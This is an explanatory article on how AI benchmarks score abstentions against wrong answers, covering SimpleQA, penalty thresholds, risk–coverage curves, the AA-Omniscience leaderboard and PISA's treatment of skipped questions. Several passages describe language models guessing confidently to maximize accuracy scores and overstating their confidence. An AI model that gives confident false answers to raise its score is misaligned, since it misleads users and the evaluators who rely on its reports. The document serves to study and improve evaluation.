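Attempting one more question raises the F-score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Claude's F-score was 35.0%, so it could have raised its score by guessing whenever it had a better than 17.5% chance of being right. The researchers point out that the F-score rewards guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers to avoid this problem.

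Whether a reply counts as an abstention or an error also depends on the grader's instructions. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which an album was certified gold. Under the original rules, a reply that gives only the correct year counts as not attempted, because it is incomplete but doesn't contradict the correct answer. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's weights, uses the same three categories but instructs its grader to mark incomplete answers as incorrect. Two evaluators could therefore report different error rates for identical replies.

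### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $p$ points. A model that has a chance $q$ of being right can expect to earn $q-(1-q)p$ by answering. Answering beats abstaining if this is above zero, which means:

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

To make answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, the evaluator sets the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solves for the penalty:

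$$p = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. In the invented test, A and B tie at a penalty of 3/7, which corresponds to a threshold of 30%.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose this penalty as a remedy for hallucinations, or confident false answers. They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. They argue that ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets the threshold at zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way, including SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains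 invented facts.

In their opening example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests will solve the problem while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to state a threshold and penalty in the instructions for each question, as some human exams do. A model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. If the instructions had said that wrong answers lose a point, Model A might have skipped many of the 40 questions it got wrong.

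In the published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call tests that state the penalty for wrong answers "open rubric" evaluations. They suggest making open-rubric variants of existing benchmarks to show whether a model abstains more when the penalty is larger. For the paper's experiments, the team ran four frontier models on all of SimpleQA with different instructions about when to abstain, according to the code page *Reproducing the experiments*.

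*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and adds that training can have the same effect if it rewards wordy, confident replies. However, the proof only shows the best strategy for a test-taker whose sole aim is a high score. How closely real models follow that strategy depends on how they were trained, and skip rates on SimpleQA varied widely. The three Claude 3 models skipped between 40% and 75% of the questions, even though most benchmarks gave no credit for skipping. Of two small OpenAI models, o1-mini skipped 28.5% and GPT-4o-mini 0.9%. So benchmark incentives can't be the whole explanation, though they may still matter.

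Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed penalty has limits. Ideally it would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm varies between users, so any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The scheme also treats all errors as equally bad, and a model can express doubt in ways other than abstaining, such as hedging or replying with a question.

### Comparing models at equal answer rates

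Researchers in selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, have a way to compare models without choosing a penalty. They have the model answer every question and record how confident it is in each answer. They then sort the answers from most to least confident and calculate the error rate on the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on. The share of questions kept is called coverage, which is another name for the answer rate, and the error rate is called risk. If $s_{(j)}$ is the mark on the model's $j$-th most confident answer, the risk when it keeps its top $k$ answers out of $N$ is:

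$$\text{risk}\left(\frac{k}{N}\right) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-s_{(j)}\right)$$

A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The table gives two invented versions for Model A, both with 60 right answers out of 100. A's confidence is a good predictor of whether its answer is right in one version and has no relation to it in the other.

| Coverage | A's risk, useful confidence | A's risk, useless confidence | B's risk |
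|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 40% | – |
| 50% | 6% | 40% | 10% |
| 75% | 24% | 40% | – |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | – |

B has only one point on its curve because it answered 50 questions and gave no confidence figures. At that answer rate, A's error rate is lower than B's if A's confidence figures are useful and four times B's if they are useless. A scores 88% on the common subset in both cases.

The common subset scores A on the 50 questions that B answered. A risk–coverage curve scores each model on its own 50 most confident answers, which may be to different questions. The common subset is therefore better for comparing knowledge of the same material, while the curve is better for choosing a model that will pass half its questions to a person. A model could do well on the curve by being confident only about easy questions, but this is a problem only if the user needs answers to the hard ones.

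The curve also shows where a model should stop answering under a given penalty. When A's confidence is useful, it gets 47 right of the 50 answers it is most confident in, but only 10 of the next 25 and 3 of the last 25. If each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, A should stop after the first 50. It would then score 44 instead of 20, more than B's 40.

Evaluators need a measure of confidence to draw the curve. Wei and colleagues tried two on SimpleQA. They asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, and separately asked it each question 100 times and counted how often its most common answer appeared. Accuracy rose with both measures. The models consistently overstated their confidence, but this doesn't affect the curve, which depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A model that reports 95% when it should report 70% gets the same curve if its more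 confident answers are still the more accurate ones.

### The Omniscience Index

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) brought penalty scoring to a widely used leaderboard. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, and has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and abstentions leave it unchanged. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

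In the first results, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although xAI's Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Claude's lead to a low hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 13, mainly because of its higher accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

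Scores have risen a lot since then, even though the current version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on both the index, now called the Net Score (67), and accuracy (79%). The gap between these figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, and so abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 9%. Its leaderboard label includes "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model may have answered when Anthropic's filters blocked Fable. If so, part of the score comes from that model's answers.

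Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

By this measure, Fable's rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. When Fable doesn't know an answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, while Carbon nearly always abstains or gives a partial answer. But Carbon must have got fewer questions right. Third place on the Net Score is 64 and Carbon isn't in the top three, so with so few errors its accuracy was at most about 66%.

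A stricter penalty would change the order. If each error lost nine points, Fable, which got 12% of the questions wrong, would score about −29. Carbon would beat that even if it had got only a fifth of the questions right. This assumes that both models give the same answers as before, but a model told about the higher penalty might abstain more.

Hallucination rate alone is a poor way to rank models, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" gets 0%. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, with a rate of 8%, even though it is a very small model that probably couldn't answer most of the questions correctly.

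Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives the benchmark's accuracy a weight of 10% and its hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, a weight of 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose Fable correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had skipped before. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its errors, 12% of all questions, would now be divided by the 20% it didn't answer correctly instead of 21%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. Its overall score would therefore fall by about 0.04 points, even though it answered more questions correctly. The effect is tiny, but using the Net Score would avoid it.

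AA-Omniscience is also the only one of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index that scores an abstention differently from a wrong answer. In some of the company's tests of office work, a model can call a tool to abandon the task. The instructions allow this only if the task is impossible, not if it is merely difficult, so a model has no approved way to withhold work because it might be wrong.

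Artificial Analysis handles failed calls separately. It retries them up to 30 times, reviews any that still fail, and withholds results if persistent failures have caused problems.

### Skipped questions in PISA

School testing has had a similar dispute for years. PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the performance of their 15-year-olds, distinguishes questions a student skipped from those at the end that the student never reached. Until 2012 it counted both as wrong. Since 2015 it has still counted skipped questions as wrong but has treated unreached ones as if the student had never been given them (Robitzsch, 2022, *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*).

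*On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) compared 11 treatments of missing answers on the 2018 mathematics results of 45 countries. The gap between a country's best and worst rank averaged 2.4 places. Six countries, including Singapore and Germany, kept the same rank under all 11 treatments, while Ireland's rank ranged from 15th to 23rd.

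| | Missing answers | Mean, all counted as wrong | Mean, all ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 12.7% | 491.8 | 501.3 |
| Ireland | 5.8% | 505.2 | 499.9 |

Sweden gained when unanswered questions were ignored because its students left more of them than most, and nearly half of these were questions at the end that the students never reached. Ireland's students left fewer than most, so Ireland fell relative to other countries when unanswered questions stopped counting. Both changes are larger than the usual sampling error of about 2 points.

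The changes are even bigger when researchers estimate what students would have scored with more effort. Akyol, Krishna and Wang (2018), in *Taking PISA Seriously*, concluded that a country could rise by up to 15 places in the 2015 ranking if its students took the test seriously. According to Education Week's *If Students Aren’t Trying on International Tests* (2018), the researchers filled in missing answers from each student's other answers and those of similar students. Portugal, which came 31st, might have come 19th or 16th, depending on the model. These figures depend on the assumption that students would have done as well on the questions they left blank as their other answers suggest.

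Robitzsch's 2021 results give a reason to doubt that assumption. Students who didn't know an answer were more likely to skip the question, even after he allowed for each student's general tendency to skip. The link was about five times as strong for written-answer questions as for multiple-choice ones, where students can easily guess. Scoring every skipped question as wrong also fitted the data better in most countries than a model in which skipping depends only on the student's general tendencies. A third model, which lets skipping depend on whether the student knows the answer, fitted best in nearly every country.

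Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier argued in *Science* in 2021 that test-taking behaviour should be reported alongside ability. Freie Universität Berlin notes that country rankings can change depending on which aspects of that behaviour count most.

Robitzsch would count all missing answers as wrong, mainly because countries could otherwise raise their scores by telling students to skip anything they don't know. A leaderboard based on answered-only scores would have the same weakness, since a model that answered one easy question correctly and skipped the rest would score 100%. But counting every missing answer as wrong rewards guessing again, which Kalai and colleagues object to. A stated penalty for errors addresses both problems, because a skipped question earns no points and a wrong answer loses them.
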